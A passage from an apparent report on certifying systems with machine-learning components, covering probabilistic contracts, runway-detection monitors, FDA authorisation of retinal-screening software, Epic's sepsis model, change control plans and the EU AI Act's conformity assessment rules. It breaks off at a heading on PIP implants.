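Later results are mixed. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes simulated drives that paired two route planners with three object detectors, before and after the detectors were improved. One planner succeeded more often with all three improved detectors, and the other succeeded more often with only two of them. *QUIVER* (2026) reports that a language-model system in commercial use gave better answers after engineers removed a component that reordered search results, although the component would have passed tests of its own task.

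A model can also improve on average while getting worse on particular cases. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), a study of language software, found that up to three in ten of an updated model's errors were on cases its predecessor had got right. Changing only the random starting point of training created new errors in at least 1.55 per cent of cases.

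*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes that improving one part of a system never makes the whole worse, which simplifies its analysis of how to choose a model for each part. The assumption may be reasonable when a mistake only leads to a poor answer, but an assessor of a braking system would need evidence for it.

### Contracts with probabilities

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, tests and suppliers' guarantees into one probability for the whole system. One example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median reading. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker does the same if there is no rain or snow, but the camera system has no guarantee.

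If the radar and the laser are both within a metre of the truth, the middle reading is too, however wrong the camera is. The tool can therefore rely on this proof where both guarantees apply and run all its tests in the remaining conditions. Suppose the guarantees cover 80 per cent of driving. After 3,000 simulated drives in the other 20 per cent without a failure, the failure rate there is below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, so the overall rate is below 1 in 5,000. The same 3,000 drives spread over all conditions would only support an overall bound of 1 in 1,000. The 1 in 5,000 bound depends on the suppliers' guarantees being true and the 80 per cent estimate being accurate.

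Vin and colleagues tried this on a simplified braking system and a drone, both in simulation. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want contracts to include more, such as how uncertain each output is, how long it stays valid and when the component must answer "unknown". They list combining different kinds of evidence among the unsolved problems.

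### Monitors that know the shape of a runway

A monitor is less likely to share the detector's failures if it uses different knowledge. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check that GPS receivers use to find faulty satellite signals. A network locates the runway's corners in the camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. The software uses these locations to estimate the aircraft's position, then calculates where the corners should appear from that position. If the two sets of corners differ by more than the estimated uncertainty allows, the monitor rejects the result.

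The network's confidence would not be enough, because a network can assign high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar images, as Valentin and colleagues warn. The geometric check can also miss errors. Four corners give eight coordinates, and six are needed to determine the aircraft's position and orientation, which leaves only two for detecting errors. If the network shifts all four corners slightly to the left, they look much like correct corners seen from an aircraft pointing a little farther to the right, and the check will probably accept them.

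Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor on runway images, not in flight. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes examining what the network computes between input and output, which the geometric check does not cover.

### Statistical verification and flight tests

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) derives a limit of one runway-detector failure in 10,000 approaches from the aircraft's hazards. Durand was then at Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. The method treats the detector as a black box and tests it on simulated approaches near the boundary between success and failure, where each test is most informative. It then weights the failures by how often such approaches occur.

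The estimate was 5.8 failures in 1,000, or 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues had deliberately stopped the calculation early to show what an applicant could do after missing the target. The applicant could use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it meets the limit, and rely on other guidance before that. They also recommend training on every runway the aircraft will use, which for Xwing's cargo airline included runways at 65 airports. The operator can check this condition because a list of airports is much clearer than "scenes that resemble the training images".

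The example varied only the distance and the angle of descent, and it produced a failure rate for the detector, not for the landing. The position calculation, the tracking software, the health monitor and GPS could all catch the detector's errors or fail for the same reasons. Estimating a failure rate for the whole system would require running the same search on the detector and these other parts together. Still, Xwing was using the work in an FAA certification effort in 2023.

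*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports flight tests of a complete learned guidance system. Daedalean, the company that helped EASA develop the W-shaped process, mounted the system on a small Cessna and flew 18 approaches in Florida with FAA researchers present. Daedalean reports that the system performed well and says it understood the failures. The flights tested the camera, network, filtering and tracking together, which none of the simulations above did. But even if all 18 approaches had been independent and free of failures, a failure rate of up to 15 per cent would still be plausible.

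Outsiders often cannot build on such tests. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), research on camera-based landing usually relies on private data or a single simulator and rarely describes the operational design domain in detail.

### Reassessing only what a change affects

Vin and colleagues point out that engineers who test a system as a whole must start again after a change, while those who use contracts need to retest only the parts that changed. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes certifying that an updated model stays within limits its developers declared beforehand.

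The experiments with the two-camera system show how skipping retests could go wrong. If the contract for the disparity model had limited only its average error, the new model would have met it, and nobody would have retested the detectors. A contract with separate limits for near and distant points could have exposed the problem with cars, but it might still have missed the problem with pedestrians, which arose only when the detector was trained on the new data.

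A safer rule is to retest the changed part and every part downstream of it, stopping at any component proven correct for every input its contract allows. The flight management system in the invented chain could be such a component, because its contract accepts any position within 2 metres of the true one. Engineers would have to retest a learned detector whenever the model that feeds it changes, because it has no such proof.

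## A retinal-screening system: approving software with its camera, users and future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, usually evaluates diagnostic software for a stated medical use, together with the equipment and operators it needs. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. IDx-DR was the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

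A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs each of the patient's eyes twice and sends the pictures to the company's server. One algorithm checks their quality and, if necessary, prompts the staff member to retake them. If the pictures are still inadequate, the system gives no diagnosis. Otherwise, a second algorithm uses separate detectors for signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, and combines their outputs. The patient is then referred to an eye specialist or told to come back in 12 months.

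### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system at ten primary care sites. They enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators, who had never photographed an eye, received four hours of training. The company froze the software before the trial began.

After the AI examination, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes with a different camera, and a scan that shows swelling in the retina. Three expert readers graded the photographs without knowing the AI result, and the majority grade became the reference standard.

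| Measure | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the system found) | 87.2% | 85% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom the system cleared) | 90.7% | 82.5% |
| Share of patients with usable images | 96.1% | None stated |

The first two figures are corrected because the trial recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true value could be below the 85 per cent target. Still, earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists who directly examined patients' eyes detected only 33 to 73 per cent of cases by the same standard.

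An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop: the trial's reference standard covered more than twice as much of the retina, novices took the pictures, and the trial selected its patients less narrowly. Testing the algorithm alone would have missed most of these effects.

The share of usable images also depended on the whole procedure. Only about 65 per cent of patients had usable images on the first attempt. The others needed up to five retries, and nearly a quarter of all patients needed drops to widen their pupils. Of the 33 patients who still got no result, 10 had the disease, so a clinic can't treat "no result" as a sign that a patient doesn't have it.

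### What the FDA authorised

The FDA used its De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, ties the software to specific conditions:

| Element | Condition |
|---|---|
| Camera | The Topcon NW400 only |
| Images | Colour, in focus, two per eye, at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels |
| Patients | Adults with diabetes, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms |
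| Operators | A training programme, which the company must test with users |
| Result | Diabetic retinopathy only, with advice on follow-up |
| Later changes | A protocol that defines which changes require a new submission |

The company also had to show that the result did not depend too much on who took the picture or which unit of the camera they used. Three operators examined 24 people ten times each, using two NW400s. Twenty-three people each got the same result from every usable examination, and for the other person one result in ten differed.

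Topcon's camera has its own clearance, listed in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, but the software company still had to test the camera and software together.

How likely a positive result is to be correct depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In the trial, about a quarter of the patients had the disease, and 73 per cent of positive results were correct. If a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, then at the trial's corrected error rates the system finds 87 of them and wrongly refers 84 of the other 900. Only about half of the referrals are then correct, even though the software and its error rates are unchanged.

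### Adding another camera

Later devices and updates can use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The makers of two competitors to IDx-DR used this route to add cameras.

Eyenuk wanted to use its EyeArt software, already cleared for two Canon cameras, with the Topcon NW400. The decision summary, FDA (2023), describes a new study at six sites, with accuracy results for 171 people photographed with both makes. Sensitivity was 95.9 per cent with the Canons and 94.4 per cent with the Topcon. Specificity was 86.4 per cent with the Canons and 91.1 per cent with the Topcon. The difference in specificity may be due to chance, but at those rates the Canons would lead to about 50 per cent more unnecessary referrals than the Topcon.

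AEYE Health added a handheld camera, the Optomed Aurora, after two studies with 317 and 362 participants. According to FDA (2024), sensitivity was 92 and 93 per cent respectively, and specificity was 94 and 89 per cent, measured against professional photographs.

Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, took on a harder case by adapting its system to the RetinaVue 700, a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The company changed both the quality check and the diagnostic algorithm. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the new combination of camera and software on 626 people, in which it detected 81.5 per cent of those with the disease.

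They also scored the system, eye by eye, against two reference standards. The AI found 97.3 per cent of the eyes that expert readers considered diseased from the RetinaVue pictures alone, but only 79.6 per cent of those they considered diseased when they had the professional photographs and scans. The first figure measures how well the algorithm interpreted the pictures it received. The second also counts disease that the camera missed, which is what matters to the patient. A supplier could truthfully put 97.3 per cent on a component certificate, and a clinic could easily mistake it for the sensitivity of the camera and software together.

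Abràmoff and colleagues, whose study the company funded, argue that a slightly less sensitive system can still find more disease if more clinics can afford it. The older system produced a usable result and found the disease in 0.872 × 0.961, or 83.8 per cent, of cases. The new one did so in 0.815 × 0.958, or 78.1 per cent, so it would find more cases if it reached at least 7 per cent more patients. This is a reasonable public-health argument, but the study did not measure how many clinics would buy the camera.

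Digital Diagnostics had expected clearance for the RetinaVue by early 2023, but the 2024 study still described authorisation as a future step. The FDA's *TPLC* listing, which includes incident reports from 2025, shows two 510(k) clearances for the company. They appear to be software updates for the NW400 from 2021 and 2022.

The 2022 update replaced the image-quality algorithm. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company tested the new version on stored images from the 2018 trial instead of recruiting more patients. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 87.7 per cent, while the share of patients with a result fell from 96.4 to 95.2 per cent. Using stored images is an inexpensive and fair way to test the diagnosis, but it can't show whether operators would take better pictures in response to the new feedback. The company tested that separately in simulated use.

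### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Google's retinal-screening system had performed at specialist level on stored images before researchers took it to clinics in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken to help patients' pupils widen.

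The high image standard was a safety feature, but it created work and worry. Patients without a result had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Some nurses discouraged people from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of people screened that day from 200 to 100.

More than a third of the patients in the American trial of IDx-DR also failed to get a result on the first attempt, so the unusable images in Thailand don't show that Google's software was worse. But the American trial had a procedure for retries and eye drops. In Thailand, the researchers later changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed unusable images alongside the patients' records before deciding whether to refer them.

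The Thai project continued. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues reported results for 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists who checked the images, at almost the same specificity. In 2024, Google licensed the model to companies in Thailand and India. The early trouble therefore lay in fitting the system into clinics, and was at least partly solvable.

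### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, offered its hospital customers a model that used those records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although the FDA had not cleared it as a device. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

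Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 33 per cent of these and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 12 per cent of those involved sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case with sepsis than to a random case without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. Epic disputed their conclusions, and the two figures are based partly on different definitions of sepsis. But the definition affects how useful the model is, because an alert helps only if it comes before doctors have recognised the illness themselves.

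STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had revised the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on orders for antibiotics, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. The 2021 figures therefore describe the old version. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training may solve the problem of transferring the model between hospitals, but it gives each hospital a somewhat different model, so validation at one hospital is weaker evidence of how well the model works at another.

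### Approving changes in advance

IDx's 2018 protocol specified when the company had to return to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan goes further by letting a manufacturer make certain significant changes without returning. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022. The agency finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

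1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol specifies how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the criteria for passing.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

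The FDA reviews the plan as part of a marketing submission. Suppose a company has an authorised retinal system and wants to retrain its haemorrhage detector once a year. It might write the following plan (the figures are invented).

The description limits the retraining to new pictures from the same camera and the same patient group. The protocol reserves a test set of 300 patients with the disease and 1,200 without it, from clinics that supply no training data. The test must show with 95 per cent confidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity has fallen by more than 2 percentage points. According to the impact assessment, a more sensitive detector might mistake dust on the lens for haemorrhages, so the test set has to include pictures from dusty cameras.

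The old model finds 261 of the 300 patients (87 per cent), and the retrained model finds 270 (90 per cent). The retrained model finds 15 patients the old one missed, but misses 6 that the old one found. The gain is 3 points, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 6, so the retrained model passes on sensitivity. If it also meets the other criteria, the company can release it without a new submission, but must record the results and tell users what changed. If specificity fell from 90 to 85 per cent, the company could not release the model under the plan, however much sensitivity had improved.

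Although the model passed, the company should look at the retinal images from the six newly missed patients. A stricter plan could limit the number of such misses.

If the company wants to detect glaucoma, another eye disease, from the same pictures, it needs a new submission with its own reference standard and clinical evidence. The camera, operators and patients stay the same, but the device has a new medical purpose. IDx-DR's label includes a warning that it does not screen for glaucoma. The warning is justified, because in the 2018 trial the system did not flag 6 of the 11 participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of the disease.

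A new camera falls between these cases. The FDA's guidance allows for new sources of the same type of input, so a plan might name a new camera with the same field of view and describe a test in which patients are photographed with both the current camera and the new one. Such a plan would be much harder to justify for a camera like the RetinaVue, which needed a modified algorithm and missed parts of the retina.

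Imaging Technology News' *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx* (2026) reports that the FDA's August 2026 clearance of a system for viewing tissue samples included a named slide scanner, cloud deployment and a change control plan. The EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification also allows for changes planned in advance.

### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, calls a part of that software "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) if it was already generally available and not developed for a medical device, or if it lacks adequate development records. The standard permits such parts but makes the device manufacturer responsible for them. It grades software from A, which cannot cause injury, to C, which could contribute to death or serious injury, and requires more work for the higher classes.

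Suppose the retinal company uses a free software library to shrink photographs before analysis. If its software is in class C, it has to:

- record the library's name, supplier and exact version
- state what the library must do, how well, and what hardware and software it needs
- check the supplier's published list of bugs for any that could lead to harm
- consider what happens to the patient if the library fails or behaves unexpectedly
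- assess updates before adopting them, and test the result.

For example, a new version of the library might shrink pictures as its developers intended but blur fine detail. The detector could then miss microaneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that may be only a few pixels wide.

This arrangement is nearly the reverse of the FAA's scheme for reusable avionics software, in which the supplier hands over requirements, code and test results. IEC 62304 lets manufacturers use parts whose suppliers provide none of this, but every manufacturer must repeat the assessment. The FDA's 2024 summary for AEYE's system lists compliance with IEC 62304 as evidence alongside the clinical studies.

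A manufacturer can also treat a pretrained model as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), but the method works less well. A bug list may include crashes, but it won't include the kinds of retina the model misreads.

### Devices built on general-purpose models

The FDA applies its ordinary test, a product's intended use, to products that contain a general-purpose model, as the agency explained in a paper for its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. A general-purpose model is not a medical device merely because a doctor could ask it a question, but a product that uses the model to diagnose disease can be one. The agency also recognised that device makers may know little about a model that another firm trained and may not control its updates.

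In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers to describe the model, its data, its performance and their plans for monitoring it in use. Later that year, the agency said it would look for ways to mark which products on its public list of AI-enabled devices contain foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). Neither step created a separate approval for the underlying model.

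The FDA followed this pattern in September 2026 when it cleared DeepHealth's software for finding and marking suspected abnormalities in chest X-rays (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The software is built on a foundation model, but the FDA cleared DeepHealth's product for that task. Another company could not cite the clearance as approval of the same model for reading brain scans.

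US law excludes from this review certain software that supports a health professional's decisions, provided that it does not analyse medical images and the professional can independently check the basis for its recommendations. A general-purpose model may therefore need no clearance to summarise treatment guidelines for a doctor, but the same model needs clearance to read an X-ray. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026.

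### What the medical route gains, and what it costs

Evaluating IDx-DR in clinical use revealed the effects of novice photographers, cloudy lenses in patients' eyes and disease outside the picture, which its developers could not have learned from the algorithm alone. It also showed that the system finds 87 per cent of patients with the disease, which is more informative to a doctor than a score on a laboratory dataset.

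The drawback of approving software with its camera is that the evidence applies largely to that combination. If three companies each want to support four cameras, there are 12 pairs to assess. With a reliable interface contract, three assessments of software and four of cameras might be enough. The FDA already requires manufacturers to specify minimum image characteristics, but EyeArt's specificity differed by almost 5 percentage points between two makes of camera with the same field of view. If that difference is real, pixel counts and viewing angles don't capture everything that matters.

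Cameras are not interchangeable, but companies can test a second one with fewer patients than a full trial needs by photographing the same people with both. Eyenuk's accuracy analysis used 171 patients, compared with 655 in its original study. EyeArt's results agreed between the two makes for about 97 per cent of diseased eyes and 95 per cent of healthy ones. This approach resembles the railway engineers' comparison of an axle counter's old and new surroundings. The method works best when the difference is small and easy to describe.

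Clinical evidence also doesn't cover the conditions in each clinic. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval to install a unit in a particular model, but a clinic that buys an authorised retinal system normally needs no FDA approval for its own room, staff or internet connection. The FDA relies on the trial sites being similar enough to the clinic. A clinic could easily check this by counting unusable images in its first few weeks. If 20 per cent are unusable instead of 4, it should look at the lighting and the training before the algorithm.

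## The EU AI Act: assessing systems whose components come from others

The EU AI Act applies the same requirements to many kinds of product, including medical devices, lifts, toys and software that ranks job applicants, whereas the FDA evaluates a retinal-screening system for one medical use. The Act entered into force in August 2024, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

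The Act assesses AI systems in their intended use, so a neural network that a supplier sells for installation in someone else's product normally gets no assessment of its own under the Act. One company, the provider, is responsible for the whole AI system. This is usually the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's accreditation body, explains that if the system is a safety component of a product such as a lift, the product's manufacturer counts as the provider.

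The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training and test data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give users instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy. The provider must also have documented procedures for designing, testing and changing its products (a quality management system) and monitor the AI system after selling it.

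### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

Under the product route, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require a third party to assess the product. The other route covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring and critical infrastructure. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

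The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

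The condition about failure is important because a component with a harmless purpose can still be dangerous when it fails. Boeing added MCAS to improve the 737 MAX's handling, but the way MCAS failed was dangerous. As with assurance levels, the supplier often has to ask the integrator what a failure would do.

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but almost none of the Act applies to products in Section B, so the laws for each sector have to impose the requirements on manufacturers.

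| System | How the AI requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Section A products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Directly, as part of the product's existing assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, in Section B since July 2026 | The Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, trains and road vehicles, in Section B | Future rules for each sector must take them into account | None set |

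The first two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union postponed them because standards were late and member states were slow to set up the necessary authorities.

The wording for machinery is stricter than for the other Section B products. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and it has a deadline. For aviation, the 2026 amendments only extended an existing instruction, to take the Act's requirements into account, to seven more articles of the basic aviation law. EASA's proposal of November 2025 is a first step towards carrying out that instruction. A pedestrian detector in an ordinary car can therefore be a safety component under the Act without having to meet any of its data or accuracy requirements.

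### A person detector on a wood saw

Suppose a supplier trains a neural network to recognise people and sells it with a camera. A machinery maker mounts this detector above an automatic saw, which must stop when anyone comes too close. The detector is meant to prevent injuries, so it is a safety component.

The machinery maker then decides that the saw should run faster whenever nobody is nearby. The aim is to increase production, but if the detector misses someone, the blade speeds up beside that person. The detector is therefore a safety component in this use too. It would not be one if it only detected knots in the planks.

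Whether machinery law requires a third-party assessment depends on how the detector is classified. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires one for machine-learning safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this requirement covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the supplier. If it doesn't, the detector comes under a different entry, for protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers of these devices can avoid a third-party assessment by fully applying harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request.

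Jacobs and colleagues argue that a component with this option is still high-risk. The AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems whose manufacturers use such standards to avoid involving a third party, and the rule would be pointless if using the standards also removed the high-risk status. The 2026 amendments support this reading, because under them high-risk status alone does not oblige a manufacturer to involve a third party.

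The AI requirements that the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation must reflect the Act's rules on data, documentation, oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. Article 25, which obliges suppliers to help integrators, is not among those rules. A saw maker that buys a detector from a supplier therefore has to negotiate for that help, whereas a lift maker that buys the same detector can rely on the supplier's legal duty.

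Unlike the AI Act, machinery law treats a safety component sold separately as a product in its own right, so the supplier can have the detector assessed and put a CE mark on it, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU law. The saw maker still has to assess the complete machine. For example, the detector might report a person within 0.3 seconds and the blade might take another 1.2 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that machine-safety engineers commonly assume, would cover 2.4 metres in that time, so the detector must recognise people at least that far from the blade. If the brake wears until the blade takes 2 seconds to stop, the distance grows to about 3.7 metres, although the detector and its certificate have not changed.

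### Who examines the evidence

The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of the Act's provision on conformity assessment, describes three procedures.

- Internal control applies to every Annex III use except biometrics. The provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation and declares that the system complies. No outsider takes part.
- Assessment by a notified body applies to biometric systems, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute for them, called common specifications. In that case the provider can choose internal control.
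- Section A products go through the procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added.

The third procedure used to have a serious gap. Jacobs and colleagues compared the procedures in all the Section A laws and found that several allow a notified body to examine a sample product without auditing the manufacturer's quality system. They consider such an examination inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, because its safety depends on how the company responds to unexpected behaviour. The Commission's first draft of the amendments required an audit of the quality system but also removed the provisions on examining and testing the AI system. Under product laws that rely on quality audits alone, nobody outside the company would have had to examine the AI system.

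Under the final text, a notified body assessing a lift with a learned door sensor must both audit the quality system and examine the technical documentation. If the evidence is inadequate, the body can demand more tests or run its own. It can also ask for the training data and, as a last resort, access to the model.

But some high-risk products may reach the market without being assessed by a notified body. If a product law lets manufacturers skip that assessment by applying harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

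Jacobs and colleagues also found that manufacturers of most custom-made medical devices don't have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in those devices. The devices need no third-party assessment, even if they belong to a high-risk class under device law, so the AI in them fails the second condition of the product route. The researchers want legislators to correct this urgently.

### Certificates and changes

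Under Article 44 of the Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI covered by Annex I and four years for AI covered by Annex III. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment even before the certificate expires. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements, or if it changes the intended purpose. Suppose the supplier of the lift's door sensor retrains it to recognise wheelchair users better. If the lift maker included this retraining in the original assessment, with a test that the new version has to pass, it can install the update without a new assessment. Otherwise, it has to find out whether the update affects compliance. The same applies if the supplier also changes the image processing without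 announcing it.

Unlike a manufacturer with an FDA change control plan, a provider that uses internal control approves its own plan.

A provider that sells at least one unit of a model before the high-risk rules start to apply can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. For example, a lift maker could sell a single lift with the door sensor in July 2028 and go on selling the same design for years. This exemption avoids reopening the approval of products that work well, but it gives companies a reason to leave an old system unchanged when retraining would make it safer.

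### Standards that are still late

A harmonised standard has legal effect once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that applies the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards for the AI Act. Its draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. That month, the industry group EAIF (2025) thought the standards for high-risk systems were unlikely to be fully available in time. The European Union still described them as delayed in July 2026, when it changed the Act's dates.

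The quality-management standard can support a presumption that the provider has the procedures the Act requires, but not that a detector's data and accuracy are adequate. Other standards have to cover those. Until they exist, or the Commission issues common specifications, neither a toy maker nor a biometrics company can use the route that avoids a notified body. Late standards therefore mean more work for notified bodies, not all of which are ready for it.

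Under the amendments, a manufacturer that follows the harmonised standards written for the AI Act also gets the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation, until machinery law has its own harmonised standards for AI.

### Becoming a notified body

An assessment organisation applies for designation to the notifying authority in its country. The authority checks the organisation's independence, AI expertise and procedures, then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Organisations usually demonstrate their competence through accreditation. The authority continues to supervise the organisation and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

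A notified body's designation covers only certain kinds of AI. The 2026 amendments introduced a list of codes, and a body needs the right combination to assess a given system. For the retinal-screening system, it would need the codes for medical devices and for machine learning that processes images and video. A separate code covers systems built on generative or general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. A body that can assess a retinal camera may therefore be unable to assess a lift, so a count of notified bodies would overstate the capacity available for any one product.

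The system appears to be behind schedule. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, a week before the August 2025 deadline, most member states were behind in naming their authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported delays in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. In March 2026, the trade association MedTech Europe (2026) described notified bodies' readiness as uneven.

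To speed things up, the amendments allow existing notified bodies for Section A products to also assess AI if an authority has already checked their independence and AI expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, their temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026. If so, it ends about six months before the rules for these products apply, and a body that applies on the last day may not have its designation when manufacturers need it.

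An organisation can apply for product and AI designations together if the product law provides for this. A joint application avoids duplicate paperwork, but the organisation still has to find people who understand both AI and the product, such as lifts.

### What the supplier has to hand over

A notified body can ask the lift maker for the door sensor's training data, but the lift maker may never have seen them. Article 25 of the Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI models, tools, services and components to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

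For the door sensor, a useful agreement would cover at least:

- where the training and test images came from, and which conditions they show
- the results for each relevant group, such as children and wheelchair users
- known ways in which the sensor fails
- a test version that the lift maker and the notified body can run on their own images
- notice before every update, with a description of what changed.

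Suppliers of free and open-source components have no such duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The exemption protects volunteers who publish code without knowing who uses it. But a lift maker that downloads a free person detector has to produce the missing evidence itself, much as a medical device manufacturer does for software of unknown provenance. This can make a free component more expensive to assess than a paid one.

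A lift maker counts as the provider of an AI safety component it sells as part of its lifts. Other companies that did not develop a system can also become its provider, in three ways:

1. They put their own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. They substantially modify such a system, and it remains high-risk.
3. They change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and it becomes high-risk.

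The third case applies, for example, if a firm buys a camera system that counts customers in shops and sells it as a safety device for lift doors. The firm then takes over the provider's obligations. The original provider has to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the manual may be enough. This is fair to a company that never meant its system for counting customers to protect anyone, but a supplier that knows its customers use its product in high-risk systems could include the same sentence. A careful lift maker would treat such an exclusion as a reason to choose another supplier.

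### The PIP implants

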